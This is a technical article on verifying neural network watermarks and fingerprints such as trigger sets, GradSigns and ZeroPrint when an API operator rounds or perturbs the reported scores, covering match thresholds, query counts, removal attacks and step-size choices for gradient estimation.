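# Verifying neural network watermarks when the reported scores may have been altered

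## What a watermark check needs from a model's output

A neural network watermark is a signal that a model's owner trains into the model to recognise copies of it later. It marks the model itself, unlike the watermarks that some companies put into AI-generated text or pictures to show their origin. In black-box verification, someone looks for the signal by sending chosen inputs to a suspected copy and examining its outputs. A weakness of this method is that whoever runs the copy controls the outputs. They can round the numbers in the outputs, add noise to them or withhold them, and some watermarks are detectable only in high-precision numbers.

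A fingerprint is any distinctive behaviour that identifies a model, even if nobody put it there. In *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) count watermarks as "invasive" fingerprints because the owner has to alter the model's parameters to insert them, which may make the model slightly worse.

Owners accept that drawback because good models are expensive to build and cheap to copy. *Don't Forget to Sign the Gradients!* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) describes a company that buys a licence to use a model in one product and then uses it in a second without paying, and a thief who sells a model on the darknet. In *LiteGuard* (2026), the thief changes the stolen model to try to hide its origin without hurting its performance, then puts it behind an API, an interface that lets clients send inputs and receive outputs.

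A developer can copy a model without its file by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. A watermark that survives in a stolen file may not pass into a distilled copy, so researchers test the two cases separately.

### Owner, verifier and operator

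The owner claims the model, the operator serves the suspected copy, and the verifier runs the check. The verifier may be the owner or a trusted third party, such as a court's expert. The check is safe only if everyone who sees its secret inputs is honest, which is one reason to use a third party. Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) point out in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* that their basic check reveals these inputs, and that anyone who learns them can retrain the model to stop responding to them.

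The operator has no reason to cooperate. Sano, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, assume an operator who denies the claim, refuses to disclose the copy's parameters, watches every query and answer, and may manipulate or block suspicious ones. The verifier can therefore reach the copy only through its API, but can study the owner's original in full. Aramoon and colleagues assume the operator has far less training data than the owner, since anyone with the owner's data could train a comparable model honestly. They also do not count an attack as successful if it removes the watermark by ruining the copy, because that would defeat the purpose of stealing it.

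APIs vary widely in how much they return. Some image services report a probability for every class. For language models, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return probabilities on request, for between 5 and 20 candidate tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step. A survey of commercial APIs in *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) also found a usual limit of 20, half the number that paper's own watermark detector uses. According to Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Anthropic's Claude models never returned these probabilities and Google withdrew them with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so of the three major families only OpenAI's GPT models still offered them. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM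 Ownership Verification* (2026) addresses the strictest case, in which the verifier sees only the final text. Most of the market withholds scores, so an operator doing the same proves little.

### Scores, softmax and loss

A classifier first computes one raw number for each possible answer, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into prediction scores p:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

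The scores are all positive and sum to 1. A language model computes such scores at each step when generating text, using one logit for every token in its vocabulary. Language-model APIs usually report the logarithms of these scores, called log probabilities.

Suppose an image classifier with ten classes receives a photograph of a car and computes the scores below. Later sections use the same scores as an example.

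| Class | 1 (car) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.015 | 0.006 | 0.0024 | 0.0019 | 0.0015 | 0.0012 | 0.0009 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
| Rounded to two decimals | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Loss if this class is correct | 0.03 | 4.20 | 5.12 | 6.03 | 6.27 | 6.50 | 6.73 | 7.01 | 7.26 | 7.82 |

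The last row gives the cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of how wrong a classifier is on one input. It is the negative natural logarithm of the score for the correct class. The loss is close to zero for a confident right answer (−ln 0.97 ≈ 0.03) and large for a confident wrong one. It matters to a verifier because anyone who knows the correct class and sees its score can compute it without access to the model's interior.

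Rounding causes a larger error in that calculation for some classes than for others. A reported 0.97 could be any score between 0.965 and 0.975, which puts the loss between about 0.025 and 0.036. For classes 4 to 10, the reported score is zero, so the computed loss is infinite.

### What the verifier reads

The least demanding checks use only the label, the class with the highest score. The classic example is the trigger-set watermark of Adi and colleagues. They assigned random classes to 100 abstract images and trained the network on these together with its ordinary data. An unrelated network would match the assigned classes only by chance. Marked networks gave the assigned class for all 100 images, while unmarked networks did so for 7% of them with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and for 1% with CIFAR-100, a related set with a hundred classes. The watermark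 hardly changed accuracy on ordinary images.

Rounding can affect this kind of check only when the top scores are nearly tied and the API reports no separate label. For example, 0.412 and 0.408 both become 0.41, so the top class is unclear. If a trigger image produces the scores in the table, the top class still has 0.97 after rounding and the label is the same.

Trigger sets of the 2018 type have a different weakness. Adi and colleagues found that marks trained in from the start kept roughly their full strength through four kinds of further training. But in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, Hu, Chen and colleagues later detected such marks in only 20% of CIFAR-10 copies after either further training or distillation, using a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of unrelated models. Their explanation is that a network can handle odd images with internal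 features it does not need for its real task, so an operator can erase those features with little harm to its performance on that task.

An exact-match check is far more fragile when it depends on a reported number. If the owner has stored the value 0.015 for class 2 and the API rounds it to 0.02, a perfect copy fails. Allowing some tolerance avoids this. Sano and colleagues alter an image slightly until the original model gives a chosen class a chosen probability, between 0.1 and 0.4, and then measure the relative error in the suspect model's answer. The error was close to 0 for an identical model and close to 1 for different ones. With a target of 0.15, rounding to two decimals adds an error of about 3% at most, too little to confuse the two cases.

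Rounding the reported scores doesn't change the text of a language model's answer, so a watermark check that requires an exact sentence still works. Sampling, the random choice of each token, can make that check fail because it can produce a different answer every time. Yang and colleagues found that earlier text-based methods performed worse as the randomness increased.

Other watermarks are patterns across many scores. In the example, a secret key could sort the nine lower classes into two groups, and the watermark could make the first group's total larger. If the first group holds classes 2, 5, 7 and 9, its total is 0.0188, and the other five classes total 0.0112. After rounding, the totals are 0.02 and 0.01, so the pattern remains. If the owner had used only classes 4 to 10, every score would have rounded to zero and the pattern would have been lost. The watermark survives only if the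 scores that carry it are large enough to withstand rounding, which is one advantage of watermarks built on the top-k scores, the k highest that an API reports. *StealthMark* (2026), a watermark for models that outline structures in medical images, relies instead on slight variations in probability, so its check fails completely if the API returns only a yes or no for each pixel.

Gradient checks need the most precise scores. An input gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as one input value changes, such as the brightness of a pixel. A verifier who cannot see inside the model can estimate it by querying the model with an image, changing one pixel by a small step h, querying again, and dividing the change in loss by h. GradSigns, the watermark of Aramoon and colleagues, uses a step of 0.0001 on pixel values that run from 0 to 1. If the true gradient is 0.5, the loss rises by 0.00005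 and the score for "car" falls from 0.97 to about 0.96995. Rounded to two decimals, both scores are 0.97, so the estimated gradient is zero and the verifier cannot detect the watermark with that step size.

### Where an operator can interfere

Rounding is a form of output perturbation, which is any change the operator makes to the outputs after the model has computed them. Aramoon and colleagues distinguish output perturbation from tampering with the model or the input, and the distinction affects what a verifier can still do.

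Changing the model means altering its parameters. The operator may fine-tune it (train it further on other data), prune it (set small parameters to zero) or quantize it (store the parameters with fewer digits). Any of these can weaken the watermark, and more careful measurement can't recover a watermark that has been removed. Changing the query leaves the parameters alone, but the model receives a different input from the one the verifier sent. An operator can add noise to an image, paraphrase a prompt or put a hidden instruction in front of it.

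Under output perturbation, the copied model receives the right input and computes the right answer, with the watermark intact, but the verifier sees a distorted version of that answer. Robustness to pruning or fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence of robustness to rounding, and vice versa. For example, a trigger-set watermark can survive rounding but disappear after a few rounds of further training.

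Scores can be distorted for innocent reasons. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and saw the log probabilities fluctuate around their averages. They trace this to other requests processed in the same batch and to differences between the machines that handle successive requests. Services also adjust the softmax temperature, a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 2 lowers the example's 0.97 to 0.69 without changing the order of the classes. Honest companies may also distort scores on official advice, since the September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that developers subtly alter their responses to suspected distillers.

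### Why a match is a statistical claim

An unrelated model will give some of the owner's secret answers by chance. With ten classes and random labels, it matches each trigger with a probability of about 1 in 10, so it matches 5 of 50 triggers on average and sometimes more. The verifier sets the threshold so that unrelated models rarely pass the check (false positives) and accepts the resulting rate at which real copies fail it (false negatives).

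*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) calculates how many matches a verifier should require with 50 triggers and ten classes. Keeping false positives below 1% requires at least 11 matches, which an unrelated model reaches 0.935% of the time. Keeping them below 0.1% requires 14. The paper tested these calculations with 36,000 trials per dataset on unmarked models and on models marked with unrelated keys. At the 1% level, the two ten-class datasets produced false positives in 0.925% and 0.966% of trials, close to the prediction. Chance matches are rarer with more classes, so 7 matches are enough for the 1% level with 26 classes. A watermark made of bits needs a larger share of correct answers, because guessing gets each bit right half the time.

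Raising the match threshold makes the verifier miss more copies. If an operator fine-tunes a copy until it gives the owner's answer on each trigger with a probability of only 30%, a verifier using 50 triggers and a threshold of 11 matches misses it about 8% of the time. Raising the threshold to 14 increases the misses to about 33%. Using more triggers can reduce the misses while keeping false positives low. With 100 triggers, the verifier can require 21 matches, which keeps false positives under 0.1%, and miss the same copy less than 2% of the time. *An Efficient and Effective Watermarking Scheme* (2026) applies this idea to video generators. It treats false accusations as the primary concern and caps their probability at one in a million. Its calculations indicate that 20 or more videos can make up for a detector that reads each bit correctly only 55% of the time.

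These probabilities hold only if the owner fixed the triggers before seeing the suspect model. Someone who queries a stranger's model and records its answers as a "secret key" will always get a perfect match. Adi and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic commitment, which the owner publishes in advance. It hides the key but prevents the owner from changing it later.

Even with a sound threshold, passing the check does not prove that a model is stolen. A false-positive rate of 1% is the chance that an unrelated model passes, not the chance that a passing model is unrelated. An owner who checks 1,000 unrelated services with the 11-match threshold should expect about nine to pass. If the owner also checks one real copy, most of the models that pass will still be unrelated.

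## Reading a watermark from input gradients

GradSigns, the gradient watermark that Aramoon and colleagues introduced in 2021, stores a string of bits in how a classifier's loss changes when its input changes slightly. With a 64-bit string, an owner who gives each customer a differently marked copy could work out which copy leaked, whereas a trigger set shows only whether a model is the owner's. But the verifier has to measure thousands of slopes, each from a change in about the fifth decimal place of a score.

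Neural networks have many more parameters than their task needs, so training can produce many different models with about the same accuracy. These models differ in details that ordinary users never notice, such as whether brightening one particular pixel would raise or lower the loss. GradSigns exploits this by adding a term to the training loss that favours models in which these details encode the owner's bits.

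### Embedding the bits

Before training, the owner makes four choices and keeps them secret:

- a watermark b of N bits
- a random set C of carrier inputs, each of them one colour value of one pixel
- a key K, which is a table of random numbers between −1 and 1 with a row for every bit and a column for every carrier
- a target class T, whose images the verifier will later use for the measurements

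Let Gᵢ be the input gradient at carrier i, averaged over images of the target class. Bit j reads as 1 if

Σᵢ Kⱼᵢ Gᵢ ≥ 0

and as 0 otherwise. In geometric terms, each row of the key defines a plane through the origin, and the bit depends on which side of the plane the gradients lie. Each side is a half-space, so a watermark of N bits is a demand that the gradients lie in N chosen half-spaces at once.

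Training minimises the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty for gradients on the wrong side:

J = J_cross-entropy + λ · J_embedding

J_embedding = −Σⱼ [bⱼ ln yⱼ + (1 − bⱼ) ln(1 − yⱼ)], where yⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σᵢ Kⱼᵢ Gᵢ))

The number yⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how clearly the bit reads as 1. The penalty has the same form as the loss of a simple yes-or-no classifier, except that the weights (the key) stay fixed and training changes the inputs (the gradients). The constant λ sets how much the watermark counts relative to the model's real task.

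Suppose the watermark is 1, 0 and the owner has picked three carriers.

| | Carrier 1 | Carrier 2 | Carrier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key, bit 1 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| Key, bit 2 | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average gradients without the watermark | 0.10 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| Average gradients with the watermark | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.26 |

Without the watermark, the sum for bit 1 is 0.8 × 0.10 − 0.5 × 0.30 − 0.3 × 0.20 = −0.13, which reads as 0. The sum for bit 2 is −0.02 + 0.27 − 0.12 = 0.13, which reads as 1. Both bits are wrong, and the penalty is 1.52. The penalty falls fastest if the first gradient rises, the second drops and the third drops a little. With the gradients in the last row, the sums are 0.152 and −0.198, which read as 1 and 0, as intended. The penalty falls to 1.22.

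Many other sets of gradients would have worked equally well. With at least as many carriers as bits, a random key almost always allows a region of acceptable values, and extra carriers make one easier to find during training. Aramoon and colleagues found that larger carrier sets raised the share of bits they could embed. But more carriers require more queries later, and a large λ reduces accuracy, so they used the fewest carriers and the smallest λ that worked. A small λ probably leaves some of the sums close to zero, where a slight measurement error can flip a bit.

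They tested 16-, 32- and 64-bit watermarks on each of three small image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 0.7 to 1.1 percentage points below the unmarked figure of 91.2%. On SVHN, which has digits from photographs of house numbers, it was 0.4 to 0.8 points below 96.1%. On YTF, which has faces of 1,200 people from YouTube videos, the two shorter watermarks did not reduce accuracy, and the 64-bit one lowered it from 99.6% to 98.6%. The CIFAR-10 comparison is the weakest because its baseline is the best accuracy the network's inventors had reported, not the accuracy of an unmarked model trained the same way. Longer watermarks did not consistently reduce accuracy more, and on CIFAR-10 the 16-bit one reduced it the most, so part of these differences is probably chance variation between training runs.

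### Measuring gradients from outside

An owner with the suspect model's parameters can compute its gradients exactly. Through an API, the verifier estimates each one from two queries:

Gᵢ(x) ≈ [J(x + h·eᵢ) − J(x)] / h

Here x is an image of the target class, and x + h·eᵢ is the same image with carrier i raised by h = 0.0001. The verifier repeats this for every carrier on dozens of images, averages the results for each carrier, and multiplies the averages by the key to get the bits. The verifier uses averages because the owner trained the watermark into the mean gradient, and the gradient for a single image may be far from that mean.

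The procedure needs scores because both queries almost always return the same label. If the API returns only that label, every gradient comes out as zero. Every sum is then zero too, so every bit is read as 1. A random watermark has about as many ones as zeros, so a perfect copy would match in about half its positions, no better than an unrelated model.

The formula is also slightly inaccurate when the scores are exact, because the slope of the loss changes between the two points. Halving h roughly halves this error, but it also halves the difference that the verifier has to detect, so the number of digits in the scores limits how small h can usefully be. The precision of the inputs also limits h. An ordinary 8-bit image file has 256 brightness levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the smallest possible change is about 0.004, some forty times the step that GradSigns uses. A verifier who can upload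 only such files has to take larger steps even if the operator reports every digit of the scores.

### How many queries it takes

For each image, the verifier sends the original once and one changed version per carrier, so s images require s(|C| + 1) queries. The table gives the smallest carrier sets and image samples that Aramoon and colleagues found sufficient, and the number of queries these require. They tested the image samples over 20 trials.

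| Dataset | Bits | Carriers | Images | Queries | Queries per bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16 | 128 | 50 | 6,450 | 403 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 256 | 50 | 12,850 | 402 |
| CIFAR-10 | 64 | 384 | 50 | 19,250 | 301 |
| SVHN | 16 | 256 | 50 | 12,850 | 803 |
| SVHN | 32 | 256 | 50 | 12,850 | 402 |
| SVHN | 64 | 512 | 50 | 25,650 | 401 |
| YTF | 16 | 64 | 20 | 1,300 | 81 |
| YTF | 32 | 128 | 20 | 2,580 | 81 |
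| YTF | 64 | 128 | 20 | 2,580 | 40 |

The paper reports fewer than 500 queries per bit for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but this figure is wrong for the 16-bit SVHN watermark. By comparison, checking the trigger set of Adi and colleagues takes 100 queries in total.

Estimating a gradient by changing one input at a time takes many queries. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems* (2026), a work on fooling software that reads text from images, instead changes all pixels at once in random directions. The number of queries then depends on the number of directions rather than the number of pixels, which is in the millions for a full-page scan. Aramoon and colleagues mention this technique as a way to save queries, but their figures are for the one-at-a-time method.

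The structure of GradSigns allows a more direct way to reduce the number of queries. The sum that decides bit j is the rate at which the loss changes when all the carriers move together in proportion to row j of the key, so one extra query per bit can estimate the whole sum. For the 64-bit CIFAR-10 watermark, this would reduce the queries per image from 385 to 65, for a total of 3,250.

Fewer queries would also make the check harder to notice. An operator can spot many trigger images by screening queries with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce ordinary inputs and does badly on strange ones. Aramoon and colleagues argue that this defence is useless against GradSigns, whose queries are real training images with real labels. Each image looks harmless alone, but the operator receives 385 nearly identical versions of it and could notice this by comparing queries.

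### How many bits have to match

A copy that the operator has modified may have lost a few bits, and an unrelated model will match many by luck. If an unrelated model gets each bit right with a probability of one half, independently of the others, the chance that it makes at most η errors in N bits is

P(errors ≤ η) = Σₖ₌₀^η C(N, k) / 2ᴺ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to place k errors among N bits. For 16 bits there are 65,536 possible strings. One of them has no errors, 16 have one and 120 have two, so the chance of at most two errors is 137/65,536, or 0.21%. Allowing a third error adds 560 strings and raises the chance to 1.06%. Aramoon and colleagues set the limit at 0.3%, which leads to these thresholds:

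| Bits | Matches required | Share of bits | Chance for an unrelated model | Chance with one match fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14 | 88% | 0.21% | 1.06% |
| 32 | 25 | 78% | 0.11% | 0.35% |
| 64 | 44 | 69% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

A longer watermark can thus lose a much larger share of its bits before the check fails. A match well above the threshold is also far stronger evidence than the 0.3% limit suggests, because an unrelated model would match 59 or more of 64 bits about once in two trillion tries.

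Aramoon and colleagues assume that an unmarked model has a one-half chance of matching each bit of the watermark, because the acceptable gradients for that bit fill half of the space. The assumption needs a better defence than the paper gives. The chance would be one half if the gradients of unmarked models pointed in all directions equally often, but they may not. Classifiers trained on the same airplane photographs, for example, could all be sensitive to the same patch of sky.

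The random key solves the problem because, for any given set of gradients, a row of the key is as likely as the same row with all its signs reversed, and the two rows produce opposite bits. Each bit therefore has a one-half chance of matching whatever the gradients are, and the bits are independent because the owner draws each row separately. Random watermark bits have the same effect. However, these probabilities are over the random choice of key and bits. Once the owner has fixed them, a chance match with one unrelated model may recur in others with similar gradients, so it would be wise to test the key on several unmarked models before relying on it.

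For the same reason, nobody may choose the key after seeing the suspect model. Aramoon and colleagues propose generating both the key and the watermark by hashing a message that identifies the owner. A hash function turns text into numbers that look random, so a cheat cannot start from a matching key and work backwards to a message. But a cheat can make small changes to the wording of a message until one works. With 16 bits and a threshold of 14, about one message in 480 would produce a false match in someone else's model. The hash is therefore safe only if the owner also proves that the message is older than the dispute, for example with an advance commitment like the one Adi and colleagues use.

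A thief could also try to train a second watermark into the stolen model. Aramoon and colleagues attempted this with a 32-bit string on SVHN. With 2,048 images per class, they could embed only about 22 of the 32 bits (68%), short of the required 25. With 4,096 per class they embedded all 32, but a thief with that many images, some 40,000 in total, could train a comparable model from scratch.

### What happens when the operator changes the model

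The longest series of tests combined pruning with fine-tuning. Aramoon and colleagues removed between 0% and 90% of each model's parameters in ten steps, then trained every pruned version for up to ten more epochs (passes through the data). They varied the thief's data from 256 to 2,048 images per class for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and from 5 to 25 per person for YTF. They then examined the weakest watermark among the versions that still performed acceptably. GradSigns stayed above its threshold on all three datasets. None of the earlier black-box watermarks they tested did so consistently.

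Quantizing the parameters to 8 bits did little damage. The 64-bit watermark lost two bits on CIFAR-10, one on YTF and none on SVHN, while the models lost between 0.6 and 1.7 points of accuracy. Adversarial fine-tuning is more of a threat in theory, because it trains the model on images altered along its own gradients to produce a wrong answer, and so changes the gradients that hold the watermark. After five epochs, the watermark had lost five bits on CIFAR-10, where accuracy also fell by 2.6 points, and none on the other two datasets. In all these cases the match was still far above 44 of 64 bits. When the reported scores were rounded and perturbed, the watermark could still be read by using larger steps.

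One of their results is hard to explain. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 or more to every incoming image, and report that the watermark remained readable until the noise ruined the classifier itself. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. If these all have gradients of similar size and each query gets fresh noise, the noise changes the loss between two queries several hundred times as much as a step of 0.0001 does. Averaging over 50 images reduces the noise's effect only about sevenfold. The test can succeed if the step is much larger or if both queries get the same noise, but the paper doesn't specify the step size for this test or whether the queries shared the same noise.

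The tests also leave out distillation. There is no obvious reason why a student model trained only on a teacher's answers would reproduce the teacher's gradients at a few hundred secret pixels.

No independent team appears to have published a test of GradSigns since 2021. That matters because watermarks tend to do worse when people other than their inventors test them. A few months after GradSigns appeared, *SoK* (2021) tested recent watermarks for image classifiers against the same large set of removal attacks. It noted that each scheme's inventors had tested it in isolation against only a few attacks. *SoK* found none of the surveyed schemes robust in practice, although no single attack removed them all. Later designs, including *Explanation as a Watermark* (2025), also hide many bits in a model's sensitivity to its input.

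### Gradients of a language model

A word can't be changed by 0.0001 the way a pixel's brightness can, and most language-model services return no scores from which to compute a loss. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen et al., 2026) nevertheless adapts the measurement to text, using a method called ZeroPrint that first appeared in 2025. ZeroPrint is a fingerprint rather than a watermark, because the verifier only compares the suspect model's gradients with those of the original.

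ZeroPrint changes words in the prompt instead of taking the small step. The verifier takes two programming exercises, cuts each to its first 20 words and asks the model to complete the code. The verifier also makes four variants of each exercise by swapping three words for ones with similar meanings according to GloVe, an older table of word similarities. The swaps sometimes change the meaning of the prompt. In one published example, "Write a function" becomes "Book a function". The verifier sends each of the ten prompts 20 times, for 200 queries in total.

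A second model, an embedding model, then converts every prompt and answer into a list of 768 numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The verifier averages the 20 answers to each prompt and subtracts the original's numbers from those of each variant. This gives a change in the prompt, Δx, and a change in the answer, Δy. The fingerprint is the Jacobian J that best links them, a table of slopes with an entry for each pair of input and output numbers:

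J = the matrix that minimises Σ ‖Δy − JΔx‖² + α‖J‖², with α = 0.001

The verifier does this for both exercises, averages the two tables, and correlates the average with the same table for the original model. A correlation above some threshold counts as a match.

This estimate uses very little data. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) notes in its reproduction of the method that the fingerprint has 589,824 entries, while each exercise supplies only four pairs of changes. The second term of the formula compensates by penalizing large entries, which amounts to assuming a slope of zero in every direction the four variants did not cover. All models receive the same prompts, so Δx is the same for all of them and the table is just a fixed rearrangement of the changes in the answers.

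### The argument from Fisher information

Shao and colleagues support the use of gradients with a theorem about a single artificial neuron, Y = f(WX + K), with an input X, a weight W, a bias K and a curved function f. Its gradient is D = dY/dX = W f′(WX + K). The theorem compares the Fisher information about W in Y with that in D. Fisher information measures how strongly the distribution of an observation depends on an unknown quantity, and the more there is, the more precisely one can estimate that quantity from the observation.

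If an observation follows a normal distribution whose mean μ and variance v depend on W, its Fisher information is

I = (dμ/dW)² / v + (dv/dW)² / (2v²)

The proof applies this formula twice. First, let X be normal with mean 0 and variance σ². Then WX + K is normal with mean K and variance W²σ², and the formula gives 2/W². Since Y is a function f of WX + K, and f does not depend on W, Y can contain no more information than WX + K, so I_Y ≤ 2/W².

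Second, the proof replaces the curve f′ with a straight line around K. Writing c₁ for f′(K) and c₂ for f″(K), the gradient becomes D ≈ c₁W + c₂W²X. This is again normal, with mean c₁W and variance c₂²W⁴σ², and the formula gives

I_D ≈ c₁² / (c₂²W⁴σ²) + 8/W²

The second part alone is four times the limit for Y. For GELU, an activation function common in language models, with K = 0, W = 1 and σ = 1, the gradient contains about 8.4 units of information and the output contains at most 2.

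The algebra is correct, but the assumptions are far from the conditions of a real check. The theorem covers one neuron with one weight, while a language model has billions of both. It requires f″(K) to be nonzero, and it holds only as far as the straight line approximates f′ well. More seriously, it assumes that X is random and unseen, whereas a verifier chooses the input and so knows it. The gradient then has no advantage if f never gives the same output for two different inputs, because the verifier can work out WX + K from a single output, and then W (as long as X is not zero and K is known, as the theorem assumes).

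The theorem also compares one output with one exact gradient, which no black-box verifier has. ZeroPrint calculates its gradients from outputs, so they cannot contain more information about W than those outputs do. The proof uses the same rule to limit Y. Comparing changes in answers may still work better than comparing the answers themselves, because it can cancel out features that many models share, but this needs to be tested experimentally.

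### How well ZeroPrint works

Shao and colleagues tested ZeroPrint on LeafBench, which contains 149 variants of seven open models. The variants include fine-tuned, merged, quantized and distilled models, as well as models given different system prompts (standing instructions from the operator). Their main measure is the AUC, the probability that a model and its true descendant get a higher similarity than two unrelated models, which would be 0.5 for random guessing.

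ZeroPrint scored 0.720, against 0.581 to 0.661 for three methods that compare answers. A fourth black-box method, TRAP, which uses the original model's parameters to search for special prompts, scored 0.712, too small a difference to rank the two given the variation between runs. REEF, which needs access to the suspect model's internals, scored 0.896. At a threshold that falsely flags 1% of unrelated models, ZeroPrint recognised 36.6% of descendants, so an owner could not build a case on it alone.

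More queries raise the AUC up to a point. Asking each prompt once instead of 20 times lowered it to 0.607. Using 14 variants per exercise instead of four, which tripled the number of queries to 600, raised it to 0.778. The choice of prompts matters about as much. With questions from TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy, the AUC was 0.622.

Rounding the scores cannot affect ZeroPrint, because it does not use them. An operator can still disturb the text, so the ZeroPrint paper tested adding noise to the logits before the model picked each word, and paraphrasing the prompts with a small model. The fingerprints of two models still correlated with their undisturbed versions at 0.865 or more. In a separate trial, the fingerprints of unrelated commercial models correlated with that of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini at 0.53 to 0.58. However, the noise was mild, with a standard deviation of at most 0.15,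 which typically changes the odds between two words by about a fifth.

Other teams have since run ZeroPrint, usually as a baseline for their own methods. In *SetPrint*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) repeated the LeafBench test and got almost the same AUC, 0.721, with 32.0% of descendants recognised at the 1% level. Their own method skips the Jacobian and compares the changes in the answers directly, after subtracting each model's average change. It reached an AUC of 0.776 with the same number of queries. They also changed the prompts differently, by swapping neighbouring letters, so the gain may not come entirely from dropping the Jacobian. The result is still consistent with the view that the estimated gradient adds no information beyond the answers used to estimate it.

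*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) reports a much lower AUC for ZeroPrint, 0.617 on 770 pairs of models. The result depended heavily on how prompts were formatted. Chat models normally receive a prompt inside a template with extra instructions, while base models, which have not yet been trained for conversation, receive the prompt alone. ZeroPrint's AUC was 0.535, hardly better than guessing, when the original was a base model and most suspects were chat models, but rose to 0.775 when the original was also a chat model. Sending every model the prompt without a template raised the overall AUC to 0.807, but ZeroPrint still recognised only 13.3% of related models at the 1% level, and an outside verifier usually cannot choose the template.

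System prompts cause similar trouble. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, put 12 models behind 18 system prompts for services such as shopping advice and medical diagnosis, and used ZeroPrint to identify the model behind each service. It was right in 48.1% of cases with reference fingerprints recorded under a general system prompt, and in 78.2% with references covering the other 17 services. The researchers also ran ZeroPrint's ten coding prompts through a commercial filter for off-topic questions, once for each service. The filter flagged 112 of the 180, so an operator using it would block most of the check's prompts without knowing they were part of a check.

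## Measuring gradients through rounded or noisy scores

A GradSigns verifier reads the watermark bits from changes in about the fifth decimal place of a score. If the operator reports only two decimals, a verifier using the standard step of 0.0001 cannot detect these changes. The model's gradients are unchanged, so a larger change to each pixel can make them measurable again. However, the loss is nonlinear, so a larger step measures the average slope over a range of brightness values instead of the slope at the image itself. The verifier needs a step large enough to overcome the distortion but small enough to keep the average slope close to the slope at the image.

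### How a longer step gets past rounding

In the earlier example, the model gives a photograph of a car a score of 0.97. Suppose the gradient at one carrier input is 0.5 and stays at 0.5 however far the verifier moves that pixel. The verifier would then compute these slopes:

| Step h | True score after the step | Two decimals | Estimated slope | One decimal | Estimated slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
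| 0.0001 | 0.96995 | 0.97 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.96516 | 0.97 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.92269 | 0.92 | 0.53 | 0.9 | 1.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.75544 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

Rounding moves each reported score by at most half a unit in its last decimal place, regardless of the step size. A larger step changes the true score more, so the rounding error is a smaller fraction of that change. With two decimals, a step of 0.1 is enough to bring the gradient estimate within 6% of the true value.

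A very short step does not always give a slope of zero. If the true score is just above 0.965, a tiny drop changes the reported score from 0.97 to 0.96, and the estimated slope jumps to about 104. With h = 0.0001, this would happen in roughly one image out of 200. Over many thousands of images, the estimates would average about 0.5, but a sample of 50 images would most likely contain only zeros.

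The same problem is well known in numerical analysis, where simulations return slightly inaccurate values. *Estimating Derivatives of Noisy Simulations* (Moré and Wild, 2010) demonstrates it with a program that takes 30 square roots of a number, undoes them by squaring 30 times, and then squares the result. Rounding errors build up along the way. With the commonly used step of about 0.000000015, the program returns the same value for both inputs, so the estimated slope is zero. A well-chosen longer step gives a slope correct to about four digits.

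### The best step length for one gradient

Write G for the true gradient at a carrier, μ for the size of the curvature (how fast the gradient itself changes as the pixel changes), and ε for the largest error in any loss the verifier computes. The true loss after a step h is approximately

J(x + h) ≈ J(x) + hG + ½μh²

Subtracting J(x) and dividing by h gives G plus a curvature error of ½μh. The two computed losses can each be wrong by ε in opposite directions, which adds an error of up to 2ε/h. The total error is therefore at most

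½μh + 2ε/h

Doubling the step halves the second term and doubles the first. The sum is smallest when the two are equal:

h = 2√(ε/μ), with an error of at most 2√(εμ)

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, start from this formula. Applied to a score near 0.97, with a curvature of 1 chosen for illustration, it gives these figures:

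| Decimals reported | Largest error in the loss | Best step | Largest slope error at that step | Largest slope error at h = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00005 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.0005 | 0.045 | 0.045 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 100 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1,000 |

Each decimal place removed from the scores makes the best step size, and the gradient error at that step, about three times larger. With one decimal place left, the error can reach 0.45 even at the best step. That is almost as large as the example's gradient of 0.5, so a single measurement is nearly useless.

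These are worst cases. Moré and Wild instead treat the errors as random, with a standard deviation σ, and minimise the expected squared error:

¼μ²h² + 2σ²/h²

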